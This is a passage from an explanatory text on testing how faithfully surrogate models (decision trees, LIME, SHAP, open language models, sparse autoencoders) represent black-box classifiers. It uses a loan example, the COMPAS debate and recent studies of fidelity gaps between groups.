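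Overall agreement only loosely limits how low a surrogate's agreement can be in one group. If the surrogate disagrees with the classifier on a share d of all inputs, its agreement in a group containing a share g of them can be as low as 1 − d/g, or zero if d is larger than g. When d is 5 per cent, agreement must be at least 90 per cent in any group that contains half the inputs, but it can be zero in a group that contains 5 per cent. Applicants under 25 make up 20 per cent of the inputs, so their 75 per cent agreement is the lowest possible when overall agreement is 95 per cent.

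Low fidelity in one group can also misrepresent how the classifier treats that group. The loan classifier approves 40 per cent of applicants under 25 and 58.75 per cent of older ones. The income rule approves 65 per cent of the younger applicants and 58.75 per cent of the older ones. An auditor who studied only the rule would conclude that the lender slightly favours younger applicants.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022). If the error on each input is the surrogate's output minus the black box's, then the difference in approval rates between two groups changes from the black box to the surrogate by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors. In the loan example, the average error is 0.25 for younger applicants and 0 for older ones, so the difference in approval rates moves by 25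 points, from 18.75 points against younger applicants to 6.25 points in their favour. Wrong approvals and wrong refusals cancel out in this calculation, so a surrogate can reproduce a group's approval rate and still get many of its members' decisions wrong.

### Fidelity gaps in real data

Balagopalan and colleagues measured these gaps on four datasets. The black boxes predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, whether law students passed the bar exam, whether patients died in intensive care, and whether defendants reoffended. The researchers compared men with women on the income and intensive care tasks, and racial groups on the bar exam and reoffending tasks. None of the models had access to sex or race.

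The black boxes trained for each task were a neural network and a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. The global surrogates were a small decision tree and a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature. The local explainers were LIME and SHAP. The table shows how far, in percentage points, fidelity in the worst-served group fell below the overall average when the black box was a neural network.

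| Task | Groups | GAM | Tree | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sex | 0.8 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| Bar exam | Race (five groups) | 13.5 | 11.5 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With logistic regression, no gap exceeded 3.7 points. Across both kinds of black box, the gaps ranged from 0 to 13.5 points for global surrogates and from 0.1 to 21.4 for LIME. The LIME figures are surprising because the researchers scored each local model only on the input whose decision it explained. SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because its values add up to the black box's output, but gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer features.

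The bar exam dataset had by far the largest gaps, perhaps because it has five groups and the others have two. About 95 per cent of the students passed, so the researchers balanced passes and failures in the data used to train the network. Without this balancing, the average difference in fidelity between pairs of groups fell from 7.4 to 3.9 points for the tree and from 12.2 to 2.9 for LIME. Large gaps can occur, but most of the gaps in these experiments were small.

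The worst-served group was often not a minority. In the 16 combinations of task, black box and global surrogate, it was the largest group seven times and the smallest six times. In the other three, all on the bar exam, it was a group of intermediate size. Checking only the smallest group would have missed the lowest score in 10 of the 16 combinations.

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites work by Dai and colleagues, who found that explanations of neural networks often differ in fidelity between groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a healthcare study in which LIME and SHAP explanations were less faithful and less stable for minority patients. It also describes an experiment in which students judged simple tree explanations to be fairer than complex ones, even though the decisions were equally biased. People who read a short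 surrogate may therefore be unlikely to suspect a problem.

### Attempts to close the gaps

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to improve LIME with a method called Just Train Twice. It fits the local model, finds the sampled points that the model misclassifies, gives those points more weight and fits the model again. The method doesn't need group labels, which suits LIME because its artificial samples have no sex or race. When the black boxes were neural networks, it reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets, but gaps of one or two points remained in some cases.

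For the decision trees, repeating examples from the smaller groups until every group was the same size did not consistently reduce the gaps. It made the gap substantially larger for the logistic regression that predicted deaths in intensive care. Extra copies of the same examples cannot help much if the tree is too small to express a separate rule for the group. In the loan example, a one-question tree trained on equal numbers of younger and older applicants would still do best with the income question.

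Making the black box itself fairer had mixed effects on the fidelity gap. After the researchers trained the bar exam network to reduce the difference in predicted pass rates between racial groups, the average gap for the tree fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points. But when they measured fidelity by AUC, which depends on how the surrogate ranks people, the gap rose from 5.8 to 7.0 points.

They also simulated a law school admissions officer who used a black box and its explanations. Larger fidelity gaps between men and women led to larger gaps in the accuracy of the officer's decisions. However, they assumed that when the black box is right, a bad explanation lowers the officer's chance of a correct decision from about 93 to 90 per cent. The simulation shows how large the harm would be under that assumption, but only a study with real decision-makers could test whether the harm occurs.

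### Checking each group

The basic check is to report each group's fidelity and sample size separately. With 200 young applicants and 150 matches, the 95 per cent interval for their agreement rate runs from 69 to 80 per cent. With 20 young applicants and 15 matches, it would run from 53 to 89 per cent, which is too wide to be useful. A tester should therefore draw a large enough sample from each group instead of relying on the group's share of the overall sample.

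This check works only for groups that the tester has thought of. To look for others, the tester can label each test input "agree" or "disagree" and fit a small decision tree to those labels. For the loan classifier, the tree could split on age first, since all the disagreements are among the under-25s. Splits on income and debt would then isolate the 50 young debtors. In a large dataset, some group will have a low agreement score by chance, so the tester should confirm any group found this way on fresh inputs.

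### A change in the mix of inputs

Overall fidelity is an average of the groups' scores, weighted by their sizes, so it changes when the sizes change. Suppose the lender starts advertising to students, and the share of applicants under 25 rises from 20 to 60 per cent. The classifier, the surrogate and the mix of applicants within each age group stay the same. The agreement rate falls from

0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 75% = 95%

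to

0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 75% = 85%.

A tester who has kept the agreement rate for each age group can calculate the new average from the new mix of ages without running the classifier again. This works only if the mix of applicants within each age group has stayed the same. Suppose applicants under 25 remain 20 per cent of the total, but the share of them with both a stable income and high debt doubles from 25 to 50 per cent. The overall agreement rate then falls to 90 per cent, but a calculation based on age alone would still give 95 per cent.

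### New kinds of input

Reweighting old scores doesn't help with inputs unlike any in the test, because those inputs have no scores. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in transformers, the kind of neural network used in most language models. Their surrogates were copies of the network with simplified attention, the mechanism that controls how much each position in a sequence draws on earlier positions.

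The first experiment used small transformers trained on 200,000 sequences of nested brackets. The sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and the network had to choose the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back. The original network was perfect on familiar patterns of nesting, almost perfect on new patterns and about 75 per cent accurate on deeper nesting.

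The researchers then reduced the numbers that control attention in the second layer to the few dimensions along which they varied most across 1,000 training sequences. With only four dimensions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original almost 100 per cent of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns it often differed, even though the original still did well, so someone who relied on the simplified network would have underestimated the original.

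A different simplification, which made each position attend only to the earlier position with the highest score, had the opposite effect. It was faithful to the original network on new patterns, but on deeper nesting it was slightly more accurate, so it would have led a user to overestimate the network. A tester therefore can't assume that a surrogate's errors will make the network look worse than it is.

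They repeated the experiment with larger transformers, which were trained on Java functions to predict the next character in code, and simplified one attention component at a time. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the networks had not seen in training. The largest differences were in predictions of words that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one component reduced agreement on these words to 75 per cent in Java and to as low as 61 per cent in the other languages. Java functions with deeper nesting than in training showed no clear drop, so a shift in the inputs does not always reduce fidelity.

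Friedman and colleagues think the simplified versions kept coarse features, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and lost finer ones. The coarse features were enough for familiar sequences. They suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data might reduce the problem, though the simplification might still lose features that are weak in the data but important for new cases. Their networks were small, and their surrogates were altered copies of the networks, so the figures do not show how much a decision tree's fidelity would fall.

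### Later evidence on unfamiliar inputs

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) showed why a perfect score on familiar inputs may not hold on new ones. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", on which the rules disagree.

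All 270 classifiers were at least 99 per cent accurate on familiar strings, so a surrogate that only counts brackets would have had a fidelity of at least 99 per cent for each. On the omitted kind of string, some classifiers followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. The surrogate would have mispredicted nearly every decision on these strings by the classifiers that followed the nesting rule most closely. A third, smaller group judged these strings by the first bracket alone. They could not have done so on familiar strings, because that rule would have mislabelled half of the invalid ones. So a classifier can switch rules on new inputs, and no test on familiar inputs would reveal the change.

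Li and colleagues also found that some of the networks had attention patterns that tracked violations of the nesting rule on familiar strings. These networks were more likely to follow the rule on new strings. The researchers found a similar link in 79 transformers that turned English statements into questions. Inspecting a network can therefore provide clues that its outputs do not. However, the researchers knew which rules to look for and had many networks to compare, while people testing a real classifier usually have neither advantage.

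Disrupting the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but it changed accuracy on new strings substantially, raising it in some networks and lowering it in others. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. A part of the network that seems unimportant in an ordinary test can therefore strongly affect accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the faithfulness of simplified stand-ins for neural networks as an open problem, but testers can already measure fidelity on shifted inputs. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) reports each surrogate's fidelity on its training data, its fidelity on shifted data, and the percentage drop between them. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends choosing shifts that preserve the supposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that could imitate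 it. For a bracket classifier, such a test would use strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A lender's tester could use applications from another region or a later year, and keep scoring the surrogate on new decisions after the test.

### The 3/n rule

Some disagreements are so rare that a test is unlikely to include any. Suppose that a surrogate disagrees with the classifier on a share p of inputs. A random input has a probability of 1 − p of showing no disagreement, so n independent random inputs all show none with probability (1 − p)^n. If a test finds no disagreements, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

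(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The rule is well known in medicine. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact formula for small trials in which no patient has suffered a particular side effect. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the 3/n version to surgeons for samples of more than 30. They advise keeping it in mind when a report gives a complication rate of zero. A surrogate with no disagreements in its test calls for the same caution:

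| Random tests, all in agreement | Upper bound on disagreement rate | Disagreements per million inputs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The bound for 1,000 tests corresponds to a fidelity of at least 99.7 per cent. The Wilson interval for the same result starts slightly lower, at 99.6 per cent, because it is two-sided and uses a different approximation.

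The same formula gives the number of tests needed to find a rare disagreement. If the surrogate and the classifier disagree on 1 input in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 random inputs (3/0.00001) for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one disagreement. With 1,000 inputs, the chance is about 1 per cent. A lender that handled a million applications would still have about ten such cases.

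The bound applies only to the population that the tester sampled, so a distribution shift can invalidate it. The surrogate must also stay fixed during the test. If the tester finds a disagreement, corrects the surrogate and reruns the same inputs, a clean result does not count as n new tests.

The rule also works within groups, with n as the number of tests in the group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety, makes this point for age and sex. If 1,000 clean tests include 200 applicants under 25, the bound is 0.3 per cent for all applicants but 1.5 per cent for those under 25. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence in the bounds for five groups together can use 4.6/n for each, because each bound then has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong.

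### Searching for disagreements

Random sampling mostly tests common inputs, where the surrogate is usually right. A search uses the tester's knowledge of the two models to choose inputs on which they are likely to differ. The loan classifier's features have only eight possible combinations, so testing all eight finds every disagreement. Random sampling would need 59 applicants for a 95 per cent chance of including a young debtor with a stable income.

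Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, built a search into the fitting of a surrogate. Their black boxes were recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. The surrogate was a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a limited number of states as it reads. The method has four steps:

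1. Propose an automaton that fits the network's answers so far.
2. Build a second rough description of the network by grouping its internal states.
3. Find a sequence on which the two descriptions disagree, and run the network on it.
4. If the automaton is wrong, revise it. If the second description is wrong, divide one of its groups and search again.

The search checks each apparent disagreement against the network's output, so every disagreement it reports is real. The researchers tested it on two networks trained to recognise balanced brackets mixed with letters. They gave the search and a random sampler 400 seconds each to improve the surrogate. With the search, the surrogates agreed with both networks on 99.98 per cent of the training sequences and handled brackets nested eight deep. With random sampling, agreement was 87.12 per cent for one network and 94.19 per cent for the other,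 and the surrogates handled only two or three levels of nesting.

Random sampling did badly because deeply nested brackets almost never occur by chance. A random sequence of six symbols, drawn from 26 letters and two brackets, has about a 1 in 482 million chance of being "((()))". The search found this sequence in about two seconds.

The search also exposed faults in a network that had learned to recognise simple email addresses and was 100 per cent accurate on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. In less than two seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The random sampler found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. But the search did not yield a good surrogate for this network either. An automaton with 134 states was almost no better than guessing on the training examples, and the researchers suspected that no small automaton could describe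 what the network had learned.

Searching for disagreements is most useful when they are rare but follow a pattern, and when a single one would matter. It works best with access to the network's internal states, which Weiss and colleagues had. Without that access, a tester can still change the features that the surrogate ignores, or focus on unusual kinds of input. Suppose a disagreement affects 1 loan application in 100,000 and occurs only among self-employed applicants with foreign income, who submit 1 application in 1,000. Within that group the rate is 1 in 100, so about 300 tests of the group would be about as likely to find a disagreement as 300,000 random tests.

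A search cannot replace random sampling for estimating fidelity. The tester chose inputs that looked likely to produce disagreements, so the share of disagreements among them does not estimate the share in ordinary use. Some may be inputs that no real applicant would submit. A search that finds no disagreements is also hard to interpret. The 3/n rule does not apply to it, and Weiss and colleagues note that their method can stop without guaranteeing that the automaton and the network are equivalent. Only an exhaustive check or a mathematical proof can rule out disagreements. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that there are options between a proof for all inputs and a score on a finite sample.

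### Average agreement and the worst case

An average counts every disagreement equally, however much harm it does. Suppose one surrogate disagrees with the classifier on 5 per cent of inputs, and each disagreement costs £200. Another disagrees on only 1 input in 100,000, but each disagreement costs £1 million. Their fidelities are 95 and 99.999 per cent, yet both cost an average of £10 per input. A random sample of 1,000 inputs would give a fairly good estimate of the first surrogate's error rate but would probably include none of the second's errors.

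Average agreement is still the right measure for someone who wants to know how many predictions will be wrong and considers all mistakes about equally serious, but it is weak evidence for ruling out a particular serious mistake. A disagreement may also occur more or less often in use than in a random test, because people choose what they submit. An applicant who finds an input that the classifier handles unexpectedly can use it repeatedly and tell others, and a developer could even have planted the unexpected behavior.

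## Surrogates that predict correctly for the wrong reasons

A surrogate can match almost every decision and still be wrong about how the classifier makes them. Fidelity measures only whether outputs match, and two rules that use different features will give the same outputs wherever those features occur together. High fidelity shows that the surrogate's features predict the decisions well, but the classifier may be using other features.

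### The home-ownership rule

Suppose each loan application also states whether the applicant owns a home, but the classifier doesn't use this as an input. Of the 600 applicants with a stable income, 540 own a home, and none of the other 400 applicants do. The 60 with a stable income but no home include all 50 of the young debtors the classifier refuses.

| Applicants | Number | Own a home | Classifier |
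|---|---|---|---|
| Stable income, all except young debtors | 550 | 540 | Approves |
| Stable income, under 25 with high debt | 50 | 0 | Refuses |
| No stable income | 400 | 0 | Refuses |

The rule "approve home owners" disagrees with the classifier only on the 10 approved applicants who do not own a home, so its fidelity is 99 per cent. The income rule describes something the classifier does, but its fidelity is 95 per cent. The home-ownership rule also has a higher kappa (0.98 compared with 0.90) and a higher R² (0.96 compared with 0.80). An algorithm limited to one yes-or-no test would therefore choose home ownership, and the analyst could not tell from the scores that this was the wrong rule.

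A refused applicant who relied on the home-ownership rule might conclude that buying a home would help, when it would make no difference. The rule could also fail in a new market. In a city where only 300 of the 600 applicants with a stable income owned homes, and the young debtors still owned none, the home-ownership rule's fidelity would drop to 75 per cent, while the income rule's would stay at 95 per cent.

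A larger surrogate can have the same fault. A tree that approves all home owners and uses the classifier's three questions for everyone else matches all 1,000 decisions. It would wrongly approve a home owner without a stable income, but no such person has applied. A tester could draw a million more applicants from the same population without finding the error.

### Tests with altered inputs

The tester can create the missing cases by changing only one feature in each application, then run the classifier on them. Reversing home ownership for all 1,000 applicants changes none of the classifier's decisions but reverses every prediction of the home-ownership rule. The rule then agrees with the classifier only on the 10 applicants whose decisions it previously mispredicted, so its fidelity falls from 99 to 1 per cent.

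| Inputs | Income rule | Home-ownership rule | Tree that asks about home ownership first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary applications | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Home ownership reversed | 95% | 1% | 55% |
| Income reversed | 93–100% | 6–13% | 46% |

The ranges in the last row depend on how many of the 70 young applicants without a stable income have high debt. A surrogate that used the classifier's own three questions would score 100 per cent in every row.

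A surrogate can predict a classifier's decisions correctly on ordinary test data while relying on different features, if those features are correlated with the ones the classifier uses. Testing the surrogate on altered inputs shows whether it responds to the same features as the classifier.

Altering one feature at a time can still miss a feature that matters only in combination with others. Changing debt alone, for example, would reverse no decisions if the tester chose only people aged 25 or over. Altered inputs can also be unrealistic. A classifier may behave oddly when given a combination of features absent from its training data, and its response may reveal little about ordinary decisions. And the tester must be able to submit altered inputs, which outsiders often cannot do.

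### COMPAS and race

Outsiders studying COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, had only ordinary data. US courts have used the score in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole, and *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* examines its use in a county jail. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica alleged that the score was racially biased. Its reporters had obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, but they could not change a defendant's race or age and have the software recalculate the score.

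ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants that was, in effect, a surrogate for COMPAS. It predicted whether each defendant had received a low score or a medium or high one. It used race as an input, along with sex, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, whether the defendant reoffended within two years, and age in three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45).

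ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for the other factors. This figure can be derived from the published regression coefficients. They give a 17.9 per cent chance of a medium or high score for a white man aged 25 to 45 who faced a felony charge, had no prior offences and did not reoffend. For a black man with the same record, the chance is 25.9 per cent, which is 45 per cent higher. The ratio depends on the white defendant's chance. If both men were under 25, the chances would be 44.6 and 56.4 per cent, and the black man's would be 27 per cent higher.

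Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) objected in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that ProPublica's three broad age bands could not capture how COMPAS uses age. A 2018 preprint said that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age, but the published version correctly refers to bands.

Rudin and colleagues tried to recover the effect of age from the COMPAS scores. According to the user guide from the company behind COMPAS, the score is a weighted sum that only current age and age at first arrest can lower. People with no criminal record before their current arrest should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. The lowest scores at each age followed a curve that was steeper for younger people, so the effect of age was not linear. The researchers estimated that the general score fell by 0.056 points a year up to the age of 33, by 0.033 a year up to about 50,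 and by 0.021 a year after that.

On this estimate, a 25-year-old scores about 0.9 points higher than a 45-year-old with the same record, but ProPublica's regression puts them in the same age band. The black defendants were also younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for white defendants. A regression that misses some of the effect of age can attribute it to race, because race helps predict who is younger within each band. Home ownership predicts loan approvals for a similar reason.

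Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from the scores and trained models to predict what was left, with and without race as an input. The table shows the typical error (root mean square error) in points.

| Type of model | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

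For every model that used race, another that did not was almost as accurate. They concluded that ProPublica's regression did not prove that COMPAS depends on race, and hypothesised that any such dependence is weak after accounting for age and criminal history.

The evidence supports the first conclusion much better than the second. Two groups can differ noticeably even when the average error changes only slightly. In the linear models, adding race reduces the mean squared error by about 0.012, which is the reduction that a gap of 0.22 points between two groups of equal size would produce. On the estimated curve, 0.22 points is equivalent to about four years of age for a young defendant. The models also left much of the score unexplained. Rudin and colleagues had none of the questionnaire answers about education, work or drug use, and some of those answers could be related to race. They acknowledge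 that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses.

### What remains disputed about COMPAS

Equivant (formerly Northpointe), the company behind COMPAS, also rejected the regression. Its *Response to ProPublica* called the models misspecified, meaning that they had the wrong form. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters replied that they were testing whether race was related to high scores after controlling for other factors, not trying to predict who would reoffend. They found a gap even after controlling for future offences. This explains the purpose of the regression, but controlling for age removes the effect of age only if the model represents that effect accurately.

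The company later also disputed the reconstruction by Rudin and colleagues, who quoted and answered its objections in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020). The company said that the formula in its guide was an informal description and that the guide did not cover transformations of the variables. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that COMPAS may transform age, as they had supposed. The company also pointed out that the models they had compared, with and without age, all included age at first arrest, which is closely related to age, and that COMPAS counts arrests, not charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, the effect of criminal history became somewhat clearer, but they still could not reconstruct the full score.

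The two sides therefore seem to have moved closer on age, while the role of race remains unresolved. ProPublica's best-known finding, which does not depend on the regression, is that among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had received a medium or high score. This is a real difference in error rates, but it does not show which inputs caused it. Rudin and colleagues found that a rule using only age, which predicts an arrest for anyone aged 24 or under, also wrongly flagged black defendants more often, by about 10 percentage points.

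### Equally faithful surrogates with different accounts

Rudin has pointed out that a surrogate may use race to imitate a model that uses only age and criminal history. A practical response is to examine many good surrogates instead of only the best one. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) does this for the COMPAS violence score. The method fixes a family of models and a maximum error, then finds the models within that limit that rely most and least on a given feature. If even the lowest reliance is high, every good surrogate in the family relies heavily on the feature. If the lowest reliance is near zero, the data do not show whether the black box uses the feature.

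For the loan classifier, the family could be all one-question rules with a fidelity of at least 95 per cent. Within that family, reliance on income ranges from none to total, and so does reliance on home ownership. An analyst could correctly conclude from these ranges that ordinary applications cannot show which of the two features the classifier uses. However, the ranges cover only the chosen family, so they may not include the classifier's own reliance if no model in the family resembles it.

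*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) mapped the trade-offs between features in models that predicted actual reoffending, rather than the COMPAS score, for 7,214 defendants from Broward County. Some good logistic regressions and some good decision trees did not rely on race. Race tended to be important only in models where prior criminal history was not, so one feature was partly substituting for the other.

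Extracted decision trees can also change from one run to the next. Islam, Eberle and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches*, fitted a tree to a random forest that predicted mortgage defaults. One drawback they list for global surrogates is that the same black box can have several trees with different structures. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) measured this problem on breast cancer data by extracting 100 trees, each at most three questions deep. The most common structure appeared in only 11 of the 100 runs, and the next two in 5 each.

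Those three structures mostly used the same few measurements of cell nuclei: the largest radius, perimeter and area, and the number of concave points on the outline. Some trees split on radius first and others on perimeter. For a round nucleus, the radius determines both the perimeter and the area, so trees that use different measurements can make nearly identical predictions. A doctor who saw only one tree could still misjudge which measurement most affected the black box's predictions.

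The paper's remedy is to generate more artificial inputs before choosing each tree, starting from 1,000 and allowing up to 100,000. The most common structure then appeared in 94 of the 100 runs. *Approximation Trees* (2018) also recommends generating more data, because an extracted tree may otherwise reflect the particular sample more than the black box. It makes an exception for a tree that replaces the black box, because that tree makes the decisions even if its structure is partly due to chance. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that people can interpret an extracted tree only if its structure is stable.

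A stable tree's structure is not due to sampling noise, but the tree may still use the wrong features. For example, with enough ordinary loan applications, an algorithm would put home ownership at the top on every run.

### Open language models as surrogates for closed ones

The same problem affects research on language models. Many companies let users query their models but keep the internal workings private, so outside researchers often study an open model and hope that the findings apply to a closed one. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested when this is justified. They distinguish three kinds of agreement between models:

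- observational agreement, when the models give similar predictions;
- causal agreement, when the same change to the input has similar effects on their predictions;
- structural agreement, when their internal workings respond in similar ways.

They compared 11 models: four from the Llama family, four from Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The main task was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question x, they calculated the log-odds of the answer,

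ℓ(x) = log P(yes) − log P(no),

from the probabilities that the model gave to each answer. They then removed one sentence from the prompt at a time. A sentence's attribution is the resulting change in log-odds,

Δℓ = ℓ(with the sentence) − ℓ(without it).

Prediction agreement is the squared correlation, r², between two models' values of ℓ, and attribution agreement is r² between their values of Δℓ. Across all pairs of models, the median was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. Removing single words instead of sentences lowered attribution agreement to 0.168. The researchers also tested the models on ANLI (whether a statement follows from a text), WinoGrande (what an ambiguous word refers to) and RACE (multiple-choice reading questions). Across all tests, predictions agreed more than attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons.

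Random variation does not explain the low attribution agreement, because repeated runs of the same test gave an upper limit of at least 0.913. But the gap between the two scores is partly a result of how r² works. Most of the models answer most questions correctly, so their log-odds form one cluster for questions whose answer is yes and another for questions whose answer is no. The distance between the clusters produces a high correlation even if the models have little in common within each one. Chlenski and colleagues checked this by analysing the two kinds of question separately:

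| BoolQ questions | Prediction agreement | Attribution agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is yes, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer is no, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Within each kind of question, the gap almost disappears, and it reverses when both models are right. The results therefore don't show that language models generally agree more about answers than about reasons. They do show that two models can give the same answer for different reasons. Even when both models were right, one model's attributions accounted for only about half of the variation in the other's.

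Structural agreement was no better a guide. The open models had very similar attention patterns, with a median r² of 0.904, but one model's attention accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in another's attributions. Removing a sentence changed the models' internal states by similar amounts (0.843), but the changes did not push their answers in similar directions (0.201). Researchers who found the same attention patterns in two models could therefore easily overestimate how similar the models' reasons were.

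Chlenski and colleagues used an open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, to explain GPT-4o's answers. It was most useful when the passage contained one decisive sentence. On the third of questions where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82 per cent of the time. Choosing at random would have been right 29 per cent of the time, and choosing by shared words 63 per cent. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right only 47 per cent of the time. Its confidence in its own answer did not help to identify the questions on which it was right about GPT-4o.

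The experiments cover only tasks with a few possible answers. They also require models whose providers reveal probabilities, which excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families. Removing a sentence can also leave an unnatural prompt, which is the same problem as an unrealistic loan application.

### Cheaper proxy models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. LIME and SHAP need about 1,000 queries per explanation, so explaining 50 of GPT-4o's answers would cost more than $100. They therefore ran these methods on a cheaper model and used the results to explain the expensive one. In tests with 12 models on sentiment analysis, multiple-choice questions and short written answers, these proxy explanations had over 90 per cent of the fidelity of explanations made from the expensive model, at about 11 per cent of the cost.

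The two papers conflict less than their headline results suggest, for three reasons.

Liu and colleagues used a cheap model only on selected cases. For each task, they first generated explanations from both the cheap model and the original model for up to 50 inputs. They accepted the cheap model only if a statistical test showed that its explanations had at least 90 per cent of the fidelity of the original model's, and then used it only on inputs where the two models gave the same answer. By contrast, the medians reported by Chlenski and colleagues cover every question and every pair of models, including a very small Qwen model that agreed poorly with all the others. Attribution agreement in their study rose when they kept only the questions that both models answered correctly.

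Second, the papers measure different things. Liu and colleagues took the simple surrogate that LIME or SHAP had fitted to the cheap model and measured how well it predicted the expensive model's outputs on altered versions of the input. They did not require the two models' feature weights to match, and different weights can predict equally well. For the young debtor's refusal, the equally weighted linear fit and the one with LIME's default kernel width give the features different weights, but each makes the right decision on seven of the eight combinations.

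Third, the 90 per cent figure is relative to the fidelity of explanations made from the expensive model. If those explanations describe the model badly, a proxy explanation could have 90 per cent of their fidelity and still be poor.

Liu and colleagues start from evidence that language models tend to behave alike, while Chlenski and colleagues found that models that behave alike often do so for different reasons. The two groups disagree about what to assume before testing, but both recommend checking. Of Liu and colleagues' two checks, the preliminary test on 50 inputs is more important because it compares the explanations on altered inputs. Agreement between the two models' answers is much weaker evidence on its own. A user who only wants to shorten a prompt cheaply may be satisfied with a proxy that passes both checks. Someone who needs to know which sentence caused a particular answer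 should remove that sentence and query the expensive model directly, which takes only one or two queries.

### Replacement models of a network's internals

Researchers who can see inside a network face the same problem when they replace part of it with something easier to read. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a small network that rewrites the long lists of numbers inside a language model as combinations of a few features, which researchers then try to name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a replacement can reproduce the original's behaviour by a different method and may contain features that the original lacks. Researchers who find no mechanism that produces deception in the replacement therefore cannot conclude that the original has none.

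The survey suggests interchange interventions as a test. Suppose a lender's neural network makes the same decisions as the loan classifier, and its replacement has an internal value that switches on for applicants under 25 with high debt. The test then has four steps:

1. Run the replacement on a young debtor and record the value.
2. Run it on an older applicant with a stable income, but insert the recorded value. The decision should change from approve to refuse.
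3. Find the part of the original network that supposedly corresponds to this value, and make the same swap there.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of applicants, and count how often the two models' decisions change in the same way.

If the original keeps approving the older applicants after the swap, the replacement has misidentified what the network uses, even if the two had matched on every ordinary application. If the decisions change together, researchers have evidence for that one value but would need to test the others separately. The survey also proposes training replacement models to agree with the original under such swaps, and looking for a mathematical limit on how much the internal workings of two models can differ when the replacement reproduces the original to a given accuracy.

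## What an outside auditor can verify

What an outside auditor can verify depends largely on whether they can submit their own inputs to the classifier. An auditor with this access can alter inputs and see how the classifier responds, which can expose a surrogate that relies on the wrong features. Regulators, journalists and groups of rejected applicants often don't have it. Some see only decisions that the provider has already made, perhaps with the explanations it gave to the people concerned.

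### Explanation duties in EU law

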